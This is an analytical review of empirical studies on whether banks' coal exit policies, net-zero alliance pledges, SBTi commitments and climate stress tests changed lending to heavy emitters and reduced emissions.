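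There is some evidence, however, that coal companies can replace part of the credit they lose. The September 2024 update separately tests lenders other than banks and finds that exposed companies borrowed somewhat more from them, though the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Green and Vallee also describe how the American coal miner CONSOL Energy renewed a $400 million credit line. Nine banks, including Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, withdrew about $280 million. Four of the remaining banks raised their commitments and five new ones joined, mostly regional lenders such as Summit Community Bank and Dollar Bank. Together they added about $140 million, half of what CONSOL had lost, leaving it with a $260 million line.

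CONSOL's experience suggests why the whole industry struggled. Smaller banks were willing to lend, but they couldn't lend as much as the banks that had left. This kind of shortfall arises in syndicated loans (large loans that several banks share) when many of the biggest lenders leave at about the same time.

Most coal companies can't fill the gap from their own profits either. The median company with published accounts in the sample had assets of $5.8 billion and debts of $1.2 billion, but earned only $90 million in a year, so paying off the debt would take almost fourteen years' profit. Because its power stations may run for 40 years or more, a company in this position will have to go back to its lenders many times.

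### Power stations that closed

Many studies of divestment measure only its effect on the cost of capital, but Green and Vallee also examined retirements among about 4,100 coal-fired generating units. From 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement, owners with one standard deviation more exposure to bank refusals were 41% more likely to retire a unit in any given year. If owners would otherwise close 20 of every 1,000 units in a year, they would close about 28 with the additional exposure. Small companies reacted more strongly.

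For this test, Green and Vallee used each bank's policy at its strictest, including restrictions that would only apply years later. Plant closures may not coincide with the date of a policy, because owners may close a plant early if they expect trouble refinancing it, or late if they still have money in hand. Across the sample of companies, one standard deviation of exposure to these policies is 0.24, roughly the exposure of a company that did a quarter of its borrowing with a bank that now refuses all coal financing.

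They also obtained emissions data for 396 power stations in the United States, the European Union and Australia. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced a station's emissions by an extra 8.5% of their 2014 level. Stations that stayed open also emitted less. Their emissions per unit of electricity hardly changed, according to the September 2024 update, so they presumably ran for fewer hours rather than burning coal more cleanly.

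New borrowing fell mainly among miners, but the closures were of power stations, whose owners barely reduced their new borrowing. One possible explanation is that power companies kept borrowing, but for wind or gas, and closed their coal plants. Their long-term debt did shrink as exposure rose, which is consistent with scarce finance. Still, the study shows both a loss of credit and plant closures, but the connection between them is partly guesswork.

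To estimate the effect on the climate, Green and Vallee calculated how long coal plants normally last. They assumed that plants outside their sample had no exposure, so the policies made the average plant in the world about 20% more likely to close each year. Without the exit policies, they estimated, coal power stations would have emitted about one gigaton (a billion tonnes) more greenhouse gas in 2015–2021. The reduction would reach 15 gigatons by 2050, or 12% of the cut in coal power emissions needed to keep warming below 2°C. If every plant had as much exposure as the average exposed one, the reduction would be 54 gigatons.

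In the final version, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in October 2025, Green and Vallee lowered the estimate from one gigaton to 0.62. The abstract doesn't explain the change, but the new figure probably subtracts emissions from the electricity that replaces lost coal generation, some of which comes from gas or other coal plants. The working paper counted emissions from coal power stations, while the published version counts emissions from "energy production". In a note to the 2024 paper, Green and Vallee had already warned that the gigaton ignored replacement power, and that a conservative estimate would halve it. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the replacement power emitted about 38% as much as the lost coal generation.

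Even the 0.62-gigaton estimate could be too high or too low. The 2024 method didn't count reduced running hours at plants that stayed open, or new plants that were never built, although most of the policies forbid financing new plants. But an unexposed plant can sell more power when an exposed one nearby closes, so comparing the two groups may overstate the fall in emissions.

### Coal's other troubles

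Coal had many problems in these years that were unrelated to banks. *No COVID-19 Climate Silver Lining in the US Power Sector* (2020) reports that coal-fired capacity in the United States and its use fell every year after peaking in 2008. It attributes the decline to cheap natural gas, flat electricity demand and state support for renewables, and mentions reluctant financiers only as an additional factor.

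Wells Fargo noted in its published coal policy, which Green and Vallee reproduce, that an index of large US coal companies lost more than 90% of its value between 2011 and 2017. A bank that cites this decline in its policy may just be giving up business it no longer wants.

Green and Vallee's comparisons within countries deal well with problems such as cheap American gas, which hurts exposed and unexposed companies alike. The same company borrowed less from its strict banks than from its lenient ones in the same year, which weak demand for loans wouldn't explain. If anything, the exposed companies' borrowing had grown slightly faster than average in 2009–2013, and adjusting for that growth hardly changes the result.

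The case is weaker for the power stations, because two plants in the same country can have very different prospects. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) models 850 plants. In its main scenario, an owner does better to close a hard coal plant once the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide reaches €46.9. For lignite, a soft brown coal that costs very little to dig up and burn, the threshold is €68.2. At a carbon price of €55, the hard coal plant in the model would close and a lignite plant in the same country would keep running. If the owners of hard coal plants also happened to use stricter banks, a comparison within the country would make it look as if the banks had caused closures that were due to the carbon price.

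Exposure did not predict closures before 2015, which is somewhat reassuring but provides little evidence about disadvantages that appeared only later. It is also impossible here to compare strict and lenient banks lending to the same borrower, because closure is a single outcome for the whole plant.

The borrowing result depends heavily on a few banks. In Green and Vallee's breakdown, 37% of the weight in their estimate comes from the former clients of a single lender, the Dutch bank ING, which had supplied less than 1% of coal's debt. Ten banks account for 88%. The effect also varies widely among banks. It is large for clients of Citigroup, close to zero for clients of JPMorgan, and has the opposite sign for clients of Australia's Westpac. Some of this variation must be noise, because each bank had a limited number of coal clients. But if ING's clients did badly for some reason other than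 the bank's policy, the average would be distorted.

Exit policies probably reduced coal companies' borrowing, by roughly 15–20% for each standard deviation of exposure. They may also have caused power stations to close, but this is less certain. The gigaton figures depend on both effects, so they are subject to the uncertainty in each.

### Mountaintop mining and Operation Choke Point

Other attempts to cut off an industry's bank loans have failed. In *Can Banks Save Mountains?*, Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) examined bank policies against mountaintop-removal mining, an earlier and narrower target than coal in general. They compared banks that had adopted a policy with those that hadn't yet, and found no meaningful change in average lending to the mining companies or in the mining itself. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks with operations in the affected states were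 more likely to reduce their loans. The researchers suspect that banks announced the policies under pressure, to improve their green credentials.

The wording of the policies helps explain this. Wells Fargo declined to lend to coal producers "engaged primarily in" mountaintop removal, so a larger miner that used the method at some of its sites could apparently still qualify. On Green and Vallee's scale, a policy that excludes only mountaintop mining rules out none of the fourteen deals. The banks also gave up very little business by adopting such policies. By Wells Fargo's own account, output from mountaintop removal mines had already fallen by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016, about twice as fast as US coal production as a whole.

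Banks did cut their lending under Operation Choke Point, the US Justice Department's campaign against certain disfavoured trades. But only a few banks were under pressure, and the borrowers studied in *Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva, Slutzky and Xu, 2023) replaced all their lost loans, according to Green and Vallee.

The mountaintop policies failed because lending did not fall, whereas under Operation Choke Point it fell at some banks and rose at others. The campaign against coal at least partly avoided both problems. Enough banks adopted precise rules that outsiders could check against actual loans, including many of the largest lenders in a business that needs very large loans. Green and Vallee add that a company's exposure to its lenders' broader climate pledges made no clear difference, while exposure to a specific ban on coal did.

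The comparison has limits because the three campaigns also involved different kinds of borrower. Coal power stations cost so much and last so long that few lenders can finance one alone, which may not have been true of the businesses affected by Operation Choke Point. With only three cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the number of banks and how much from the kind of borrower.

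### Looser policies since 2021

Green and Vallee's loan data end in 2021, when banks were still tightening their rules, and some have since relaxed them. In late 2023, Bank of America dropped its pledge not to finance new thermal coal mines and promised only enhanced checks first, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks pour $385B into coal since COP26*. On Green and Vallee's scale, that would lower the bank's score by about 0.14, since two of the fourteen deals involve a new mine. The change is modest, but it again allows project finance, which most banks had restricted first.

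The $385 billion in that headline comes from Urgewald, a German campaign group, and covers about three years after the UN climate summit in Glasgow in November 2021. In Europe, Barclays and Deutsche Bank provided the most. Barclays is the bank whose policy covers thirteen of the fourteen deals. A strict policy and a large coal business are compatible because Barclays' threshold depends on a company's share of revenue from coal, and a big, diversified power company can burn a great deal of coal while staying under 50%. (Deutsche Bank, for its part, told InvestmentNews that it had cut the emissions associated with its finance for coal mining by 42% between 2021 and 2024.)

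The total shows that coal companies still had access to a lot of bank money, and world coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote. Exit policies may still be working, though, because coal companies might have borrowed even more without them.

A retreat by the banks could have a larger effect than the change in their scores suggests. If Green and Vallee are right that owners closed plants partly because they expected credit to become scarce, the closures depended on owners believing that banks would impose restrictions planned for later, such as Barclays' 10% threshold for 2030. An owner who has watched one bank withdraw its pledge has less reason to believe the others, and may keep the plant open and see whether the loan can be refinanced when it comes due.

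## Net-zero banking alliances and bank lending

In addition to bans on coal, many banks made the Net-Zero Banking Alliance's broader pledge. By 2023 the alliance had 138 members from 44 countries. *The Economics of Net Zero Banking* (Morse and Sastry, 2024) reports that banks with net-zero commitments held $74 trillion in 2024, or 41% of the world's bank assets.

### What members promised

A bank that joined the alliance pledged to reach net zero by 2050 and had 18 months to set interim targets for 2030 or sooner, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. Within three years, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors: agriculture, aluminium, cement, coal, property, iron and steel, oil and gas, power generation, and transport. It also had to publish a plan, disclose its progress, and have an outside body check its targets within four years. *Business as Usual*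 (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024), the most detailed study of the alliance, describes it as one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks, if not the strictest.

However, the rules let each bank choose which sectors to start with and how to reach its targets. It could lend less to oil companies, lend more to wind farms, or keep lending to oil companies while pressing them to pollute less. By September 2023, 24 of the 34 members in the euro area had set sector targets, mostly for power generation, oil and gas, or transport. Only four had a target for coal. Banca Ifis, an Italian bank, had a target only for transport.

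Members reported their own progress. A bank that didn't report could lose its membership, but Sastry and colleagues found no clear penalty for a bank that reported faithfully and missed its targets. The German bank GLS, a founding member, left in 2023 after campaign groups calculated that the alliance's largest banks had put $270 billion into fossil fuel expansion since joining. GLS's spokesperson complained in a New York Times article (republished in The Japan Times, 2024) that reporting was a fair bit of work but "doesn't have any consequences". Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2024 that his bank would use the word "commitment" much more sparingly and distinguish aspirations from binding promises.

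### Financed emissions

The targets applied to financed emissions, the part of its borrowers' greenhouse gas emissions that a bank counts as its own. Under the usual method, a bank's share of a company's emissions equals its share of the company's funding. For example, a bank that has lent €100 million to an oil company with €1 billion in total debt and equity counts 10% of the company's emissions. If the company emits 800,000 tonnes a year, the bank counts 80,000 tonnes.

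A rise in the oil company's share price therefore makes the bank look greener. If the company's debt and equity become worth €1.25 billion, the bank's share drops to 8% and its financed emissions drop to 64,000 tonnes, even though the loan hasn't changed and the company pollutes as much as before.

A target can limit the total number of tonnes, or it can limit intensity, meaning tonnes per unit of something else, such as electricity generated or money lent. A bank can meet an intensity target by adding clean loans to the dirty ones. Say the bank in the example takes over another lender's €10 million loan to the oil company and also lends €50 million to a wind developer with negligible emissions:

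| | Oil loans | Wind loans | Financed emissions | Tonnes per €1 million lent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | €100 million | none | 80,000 tonnes | 800 |
| After | €110 million | €50 million | 88,000 tonnes | 550 |

The bank has cut its intensity by 31% while lending 10% more to oil. A separate target for oil and gas would prevent this, since the wind loan wouldn't count towards it. The same method would still work within power generation, the sector members targeted most often, because that sector includes both coal plants and wind farms. A limit on total tonnes is harder to get around, but a bank can meet one without helping the climate by letting another lender take over its oil loans.

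### Members and other banks compared

It is easier to establish whether members changed their lending than whether they met their targets. Sastry and colleagues used AnaCredit, the European Central Bank's register of business loans, which records the lender, borrower, amount and interest rate for loans to nearly every euro-area company that owes a bank more than €25,000. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. For lending outside the euro area, the researchers used supervisory reports that break down each bank's worldwide loans by industry. These reports are important because more than three quarters of euro-area banks' lending to mining, which in these statistics includes oil and gas extraction, went to borrowers outside the euro area.

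In an earlier version of the paper, Sastry and colleagues first reported that members lent about 20% less to companies in their targeted sectors after joining, a figure that a member would probably put in its own progress report. Members' lending to those companies also fell by 13% relative to their other lending. Someone who saw only these figures would credit the alliance with the decline.

But banks outside the alliance also reduced their lending to these industries, and by the same amount, according to The Japan Times. The paper gives no separate percentage for non-members, though its comparison of the two groups is consistent with that report. New technology and government policy were changing these industries at the time, so many companies may have wanted to borrow less, whichever bank they used.

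To remove such trends, the researchers extended the difference-in-differences method by one more step. Imagine that members' lending falls from 100 to 80 in targeted sectors and from 100 to 93 in other sectors. Over the same years, non-members' lending falls from 100 to 81 in the first group of sectors and from 100 to 94 in the second. The effect of the alliance is then:

[(80 − 100) − (93 − 100)] − [(81 − 100) − (94 − 100)] = −13 − (−13) = 0

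In their most demanding test, Sastry and colleagues also compared members and non-members that were lending to the same company in the same year. They estimated that joining the alliance raised lending to targeted sectors by about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval rules out a cut of more than about 2.6%, though their less demanding tests allow cuts of a little over 4%. Members were 3 percentage points more likely to take on a new borrower in a targeted sector, and less than 1 point more likely to drop an existing one.

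For mining, the worldwide data rule out a cut of more than 4.0%. The register adds little, because few mining companies in the euro area borrow from several banks. Comparisons of banks lending to the same mining company are compatible with anything from a 12% cut to a 12% increase.

Interest rates in the targeted sectors didn't respond either, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 5 basis points. Mining companies paid member banks an estimated 24 basis points more after the pledge. That difference could easily be chance, but the interval is wide enough to include a meaningful increase of 55 basis points.

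A bank could have honoured its pledge by financing clean energy rather than by cutting off finance for oil. To test this, the researchers searched the names of power projects in the register for words such as "solar" and "wind" in several European languages. They counted €36 billion of project finance for renewables in 2023, out of €56 billion for all power generation. Members had been slowly catching up with other banks, but mostly before they joined. The researchers estimated that joining increased renewable finance by about 9%, with an interval running from a 27% fall to a 62% rise. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the alliance increased renewable finance.

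Sastry and colleagues also looked for signs that member banks had persuaded their borrowers to change. Companies whose main lender had joined were no more likely to adopt an emissions target validated by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks such targets against climate science. However, almost none of the more than one million borrowers in the register had one. The number rose from close to zero in 2018 to nearly 200 in 2023, and most borrowers were far too small to seek validation.

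Actual emissions are a better test. The European Union's carbon market requires large polluters to measure what they emit, and the researchers matched 844 of these companies to their banks. After their main lender joined, the companies' emissions fell by about 1% relative to other companies, with an interval from a 7.5% fall to a 5.5% rise. This rules out a very large effect, but the study could have missed a worthwhile cut of 5%. The paper's claim to rule out "even moderate-sized effects" is right for lending to the targeted sectors but too strong for emissions and renewables.

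The member banks' own ESG ratings from the research firm MSCI rose by more than half a notch after the alliance began, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA. Their environmental scores rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale. These are before-and-after comparisons among members only, so they have the same weakness as the 20% fall in lending. If MSCI was becoming more generous to banks in general, the alliance may deserve less credit for the upgrades.

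### The alliance's defence

Sarah Kemmitt, who led the alliance's secretariat, responded to the study by saying it was "premature to draw conclusions" because members had only just begun to publish their plans. The dates partly support her. A bank that joined at the launch in April 2021 had until October 2022 to set its first targets, and the loan data end in September 2023, so they cover less than a year of lending after the earliest deadline. Many of the loans on the books would also have predated the pledge.

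More time might not have helped the alliance much. The TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* describes a review of 36 of the world's largest banks, which on average met only 18% of the review's 77 criteria for a credible transition. From one year to the next, 95% of the scores stayed the same, and most of the banks that updated their policies weakened their disclosures. The review grades published policies rather than loans and isn't limited to alliance members, but it doesn't show banks making faster progress. The alliance has since closed, so nobody can know what its members would have done by 2030 if it had continued.

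A related defence is that persuading borrowers takes years. A steelmaker that borrows to replace a coal-fired furnace adds to its bank's high-emission lending today, but may not cut its emissions until the new furnace opens. Morse and Sastry accept that in the short run such a loan can look exactly like greenwashing (claiming to be greener than one is). If a bank was pressing its borrowers seriously, at least some of them should have set targets. But the data contain so few targets that the lack of any increase is weak evidence that members weren't trying.

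The hardest defence to test is that the alliance changed what all banks regarded as normal. If non-members cut their lending because members had made financing oil less acceptable, comparing the two groups would miss that influence and show no effect. Rachedi (2025), who discussed the paper at a Bank of Spain conference, raised a version of this possibility, noting that mining's share of lending fell at both groups of banks. He suggested that some banks might be "greenhushing", or cutting emissions without advertising it.

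Comparing members with non-members can't show whether a new norm spread to all banks, but total lending provides some evidence. If the norm had spread, euro-area banks' worldwide lending to mining should have fallen, but Sastry and colleagues describe it as stable. It fell sharply in the United States after 2020 and rose in other rich countries, which looks more like a response to local business conditions than to a pledge made in Glasgow. Still, lending might have grown without the alliance, in which case the stable total would hide a real effect.

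Rachedi also raises two statistical objections. The first is that members are on average more than ten times as large as other banks, so the pandemic may have affected the two groups differently. The second is that banks joined at different dates, and the method sometimes compares late joiners with early ones. If the early joiners are still cutting their lending, a late joiner that cuts by the same amount will appear to have done nothing. Such errors could hide a modest effect, but it would take an unusual coincidence for them to hide a large one in both the euro-area and the worldwide data.

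### An earlier pledge with a larger effect

Some banks seem to have moved money away from high emitters after making a voluntary pledge. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) examines 27 banks that made commitments through the SBTi between 2015 and 2018, years before the alliance existed. The sample covers 2,216 companies worldwide that used syndicated loans. A company counted as exposed if it had borrowed between 2000 and 2012 from a bank that later made the commitment.

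After the banks committed, high-emission companies that had one of them as a lender borrowed less. For each standard deviation of emissions, their total debt fell by 5.5% and their bank debt by 10.4%, relative to companies without such a lender. A company one standard deviation above another emits roughly fifteen times as much. The companies didn't make up the difference with bonds or with loans from other banks. Their interest costs rose by only about 2% of the average, so most of the effect was on how much they borrowed rather than on the interest they paid.

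The best evidence comes from individual loans. Kacperczyk and Peydró compared committed and uncommitted banks that served the same company in the same quarter, much as Green and Vallee did for coal. Committed banks were about 12% less likely to join a loan for each standard deviation increase in the company's emissions. When they did join, they lent as much as before.

Yet the companies' emissions didn't fall. The companies shrank, invested less and became more profitable, which suggests that they dropped their least profitable projects and kept their existing plants running. They didn't adopt more climate targets. Their environmental ratings from MSCI rose, mainly because they disclosed more, while their environmental spending hardly changed. The higher ratings apparently didn't persuade the banks, which kept cutting credit to these companies.

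Both studies look at voluntary pledges by big banks, and some of the banks are the same. BBVA, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, ING and Société Générale all committed through the SBTi early on and joined the alliance in 2021. Kacperczyk and Peydró attribute the different results to timing and sincerity. In 2015 climate pledges were unusual, and a bank that made one probably meant it, but by 2021 they had become common practice among large banks.

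The overlap between the two groups suggests another explanation. Sastry and colleagues measure changes from 2018, by which time the early movers may already have dropped the clients they were most willing to lose. Joining the alliance three years later would then have required nothing new of them. This would pull the average effect towards zero, but it can't explain the whole result because most of the 34 members were not early movers.

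The borrowers also differ. Kacperczyk and Peydró's companies had average debts of $1.2 billion. In the euro-area register, a bank had lent a company €187,000 on average, and the main estimates give a small haulier as much weight as an oil major. If a bank refused two or three very large polluters, those estimates would barely change. The refusals would affect the worldwide figures for mining, which are based on euros lent rather than the number of borrowers, but those figures show no retreat either.

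The earlier pledge may also have done less than it seems. Oil prices collapsed around the time the first banks committed, although the result holds when Kacperczyk and Peydró leave out oil and gas. When they compare companies only within narrow industries, the estimated effect on total debt stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant. The SBTi had no finished framework for loans until 2022, and its early guidance for banks mainly concerned emissions from their own operations, such as offices. ING joined in June 2015 but announced only in September 2018 that it would steer its €500 billion loan book towards the Paris goals.

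The comparison within each company makes it likely that these banks did pull back from heavy polluters, but it is less clear that the pledge was the reason. Kacperczyk and Peydró concede that the committed banks may have worried more than other banks about future climate laws. In that case, they would probably have cut the same loans without signing the pledge.

### Why a bank would sign

High emitters are good customers for banks because they tend to own valuable plants and earn a steady income, and many have used the same bank for decades. Companies developing clean technology, by contrast, are often young and risky. Morse and Sastry ask why a bank that cared only about profit would promise to shift its lending from high emitters to these companies.

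They find several possible reasons. A carbon tax or a cheaper rival technology could leave a coal company unable to repay its loans, so a bank might reduce its default risk by lending elsewhere. The transition also creates new business. McKinsey estimates that it needs $9.2 trillion of investment a year, and a bank that learns early how to judge a wind farm or a building retrofit may win more of those loans or charge more for them.

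These are reasons to make green loans, which a bank can do without joining an alliance. If a bank signs because it already expects to profit from green lending, the pledge won't change its behaviour, which is what Sastry and colleagues found. *Walking the Talk?* (2025), the most favourable recent evidence, draws on a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener lending practices than non-signatories, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. The pledges may have caused this, but here too, greener banks may have been more willing to sign.

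The pledge itself can benefit a bank, since a better rating can attract institutional investors to its shares. Rachedi asks why every bank didn't join if members got higher ratings without changing their lending. Size may be part of the answer. The average member had assets of €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for other euro area banks. A large listed bank has more use for a good rating and more staff to fill in the reports.

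The kind of bank that signed also seems to have changed. Among the early SBTi banks, those with more institutional shareholders and more loyal customers were more likely to commit, while the amount they lent to heavy polluters made no difference. By contrast, before the alliance began, its future members in the euro area had 1.39% of their worldwide lending in mining, compared with 0.47% at other banks. They had more to gain from a greener reputation, but also more business to lose if they lived up to it.

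Morse and Sastry also consider banks that sign in order to prepare for regulation. A bank that expects its supervisor to require more capital against high-emission loans has a reason to reduce those loans early, whether or not it belongs to an alliance. That reason is stronger when the supervisor seems more likely to act.

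## The central-bank climate network and climate stress tests

Bank supervisors, unlike the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, can require a bank to fund more of a loan with its shareholders' money, which makes the loan more expensive, and can penalise a bank that ignores them. On climate change they have mostly used gentler tools, such as common scenarios, guidance and stress tests without a pass mark. Several studies suggest that the tests changed lending somewhat, but disagree on whether heavy emitters ended up with less credit or more.

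### What the NGFS can and cannot do

The NGFS had 149 members from more than 92 countries by January 2026, according to *International Collaboration* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Any central bank or banking supervisor can apply if it commits to the network's aims. In 2024 the members' working groups held more than 115 meetings, conferences and webinars and issued 19 publications.

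The network has no authority over banks or its own members, and its recommendations are non-binding. It isn't a standard-setting body like the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital. The assembly of all members and the smaller steering committee, which approves publications, both decide by consensus, so a few reluctant members can weaken a recommendation. The network charges no fees and has no budget, and the Banque de France provides its secretariat. The three US banking agencies, which left in early 2025, told GAO that they had adopted none of the network's recommendations while they were members.

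The network's most widely used product is its set of climate scenarios, each of which gives a possible path for carbon prices, energy use and economic output over several decades. An academic consortium designs them with the network, and Bloomberg Philanthropies and the ClimateWorks Foundation pay for the work. The network's charter gives funders no say over the results. Sharing scenarios lets supervisors in different countries start from the same carbon price and compare their findings.

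The effect of membership alone on fossil fuel lending would be hard to measure. A comparison between countries would have to separate the effect of joining from whatever made a central bank worry about the climate, and few large economies remain outside the network to compare with. The studies described below instead compare banks that took a stress test with banks that didn't, mostly in countries whose central banks all belong to the network.

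The scenarios also need an estimate of the damage from warming itself. In November 2024 the network sharply raised its damage estimates based on a paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. The paper projected that climate change would leave average incomes worldwide about 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be. Other economists then showed that anomalous data for a single country, Uzbekistan, strongly influenced the projections, and *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. The retraction matters mainly for physical risk, meaning losses from heat, floods and storms. A bank deciding whether to lend to an oil company is more concerned with transition risk, which in these scenarios depends mostly on the carbon price. The two stress tests that researchers have studied most closely also predate the paper.

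### From a carbon price to a loss on a loan

A climate stress test usually starts with a carbon price, because most scenarios represent climate policy that way. Economic models then estimate how a rise in that price, say from €50 to €150 a tonne, would affect each industry's costs and sales. The French supervisor distinguished 55 sectors, whereas ordinary stress tests use broad classes of assets.

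The next step is to estimate the effect on individual borrowers. For example, a steelmaker might emit 400,000 tonnes a year and make a profit of €50 million. If it pays for every tonne, the higher carbon price costs it another €40 million. It passes half of this on to its customers and absorbs the other €20 million, so its profit falls to €30 million.

A less profitable company is more likely to default. Say the bank's model raises the steelmaker's chance of defaulting in a given year from 1% to 2%. The bank has lent it €100 million and expects to lose 40% of that if it defaults, so the expected loss doubles:

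- before: €100 million × 1% × 40% = €400,000 a year;
- after: €100 million × 2% × 40% = €800,000 a year.

The bank would have to charge the steelmaker 40 basis points more to cover the difference. It repeats the calculation across its loans and sends the results to the supervisor, which questions the methods, compares them with those of other banks and gives feedback.

Every step involves guesswork. The steelmaker's profit would hardly change if it could pass on all of the higher cost, but would fall to €10 million if foreign rivals prevented it from passing on any. Default models also rely on data from past failures, and hardly any company has yet failed because of a carbon price of €150.

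### The French pilot and the ECB test

France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, ran a pilot between July 2020 and April 2021. Nine banking groups with 85% of the French banking system's assets took part voluntarily, alongside insurers. They simulated three scenarios based on the network's recommendations. The scenarios ran to 2050, whereas an ordinary stress test covers three to five years. Up to 2025 they had to assume that their loan books stayed the same, which showed what would happen if they did nothing. From 2025 to 2050 they could change whom they lent to, so the supervisor also learned how they planned to respond.

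The banks struggled to model physical risk because they often didn't know where their borrowers' factories or mortgaged buildings were. The results on transition risk were fairly reassuring. The most sensitive sectors made up only 9.7% of the banks' corporate lending, and an analyst quoted in The European's *Supervisory pilot reveals moderate exposure to climate risks* put the net effect on the cost of bad loans at under 20 basis points. No bank could fail the exercise. It had no effect on capital requirements, and the ACPR published no results for individual banks.

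The European Central Bank (ECB) followed with a test that was compulsory for the large banks it supervises directly. It sent them the detailed methodology in October 2021 and ran the exercise in 2022. *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) describes the test's three modules. All the banks answered a questionnaire about their climate risk management and reported their exposure to high-emitting industries, including financed emissions. Forty-one of them also had to project their own losses under common scenarios, and these projected losses totalled about €70 billion.

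That total was probably too low, because many of the banks' models captured only some of the ways climate change could hurt borrowers. About 60% of banks had no framework for climate stress testing, and only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. Yet almost two thirds of the banks' income from non-financial corporate customers came from emission-intensive industries.

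Losses projected in the ECB test did not automatically raise the amount of capital a bank had to hold. The results fed into the ECB's annual review of each bank, but only as a qualitative judgement. *Climate stress tests* (2023), a review of both exercises by the French climate economics institute I4CE, found that they had played only a limited role in banks' decisions.

De Bandt and colleagues suggest that a bank might respond anyway, either because it discovers risks it had overlooked or because it expects the supervisor to keep watching. In their theoretical model, a bank that learns a borrower is riskier has to charge more to break even. But the higher rate drives away safer borrowers or leads the remaining ones to take bigger risks, so above a certain point the bank refuses to lend.

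### Large borrowers after the French pilot

*Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that French banks lent more to risky emitters after the pilot, at higher interest rates. The study used data on syndicated loans, so the borrowers were mostly large companies. It compared high-risk with low-risk borrowers at banks that took part in the pilot, and did the same at banks that didn't.

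The estimated effect changed a great deal between drafts. In April 2023 Fuchs and colleagues measured a borrower's transition risk by its bad press on emissions, pollution and environmental policy. By that measure, participating banks lent high-risk companies 5% more and charged them 9.8 basis points more. In the June 2024 draft they used carbon emissions instead, and the estimates rose to 38% more lending and an extra 16 basis points. They report that other measures of transition risk, including the one based on bad press, don't change their findings. The direction of the effect may therefore be sound, but its size remains unclear.

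In 2023 the researchers reported that borrowers from participating banks were more likely to set targets for cutting emissions and to assess the environmental effects of their projects. By June 2024 they had added that these borrowers used a higher share of renewable energy, and that participating banks were more likely to give heavy emitters loans for green purposes or tied to sustainability goals.

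In every version, however, the borrowers didn't reduce their carbon emissions or drop polluting suppliers. Fuchs and colleagues still said so in the October 2023 abstract. In the June 2024 abstract, they say only that credit from a participating bank "facilitates borrowers' efforts to improve environmental performance", and they leave the finding that emissions hadn't fallen to the introduction.

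The researchers believe that the pilot taught banks to take a longer view and help their customers adapt. As evidence, they cite their finding that participating banks talked more about carbon emissions and stress-test scenarios in calls with investors. But the banks may instead have found the results reassuring. A bank that expects only moderate losses from heavy emitters, and can charge them more, has a reason to keep lending.

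Nine banking groups from one country are also a small sample. Anything else that set large French banks apart in 2020 and 2021 could be mistaken for an effect of the pilot. Fuchs and colleagues reached the same conclusions after checking for effects of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the later ECB test, and after adjusting for banks having volunteered.

### Less credit after the ECB test

The ECB test seems to have had the opposite effect on lending. *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025) compares the tested banks with other euro-area banks before and after the exercise, using AnaCredit, the same credit register that Sastry and colleagues used. The tested banks significantly reduced their credit to emission-intensive industries relative to the others, and smaller borrowers were affected more.

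Only the banks that did best in the test made a significant cut. Gschossmann and colleagues conclude that banks with more advanced risk management give more weight to transition risk when they lend. This seems plausible, because a bank that doesn't know its borrowers' emissions can't easily lend less to the heaviest emitters. But a bank with good climate data had presumably been working on the subject for years, and might have reduced the same loans without the test.

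Other research suggests that climate supervision has more effect on banks already inclined to act. De Bandt and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aiello, who found that the ECB's climate supervision shifted credit towards low emitters, especially at banks with climate commitments. Even in the French study, where lending rose, members of the UN's environmental finance programme responded more strongly. Yet joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made no measurable difference, which is odd given these findings. Perhaps the banks that meant their pledges didn't collect the data they needed to act on them until a supervisor asked for it.

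### Interest rates after the ECB test

De Bandt and colleagues studied the spread borrowers paid, which is the part of the interest rate that a bank adds to a benchmark rate. Their data, also from AnaCredit, cover 2.2 million observations of new loans in the two years before and after October 2021. They asked whether the spread rose more steeply with a borrower's carbon intensity (its emissions per euro of sales) after the test, and whether this change was larger at tested banks than at smaller, untested ones.

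Both groups of banks already charged heavy emitters a little more before the test. The published coefficients imply a premium of about 14 basis points for each standard deviation of carbon intensity, and a borrower one standard deviation above another emits roughly eight times as much per euro of sales. After the test, the estimated change in this premium at the tested banks relative to the others was about 1 basis point, which is statistically insignificant. The margin of error runs from roughly −11 to +13 basis points, so a modest increase is still possible.

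The researchers then broke down the average. They found no sign that banks charged a given existing customer more because of its emissions. New borrowers paid about 10 basis points more for each standard deviation of carbon intensity. Among existing customers as a group, the premium for high emissions fell, which de Bandt and colleagues attribute to banks moving new loans away from the most carbon-intensive of these customers. The two changes almost cancelled out.

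On a loan of €100 million, an extra 10 basis points of interest comes to €100,000 a year, which wouldn't stop many projects. If a company raises half its money from lenders, paying them 10 basis points more lifts an 8% cost of capital to 8.05%. The median loan in the study was only about €50,000, on which 10 basis points cost €50 a year.

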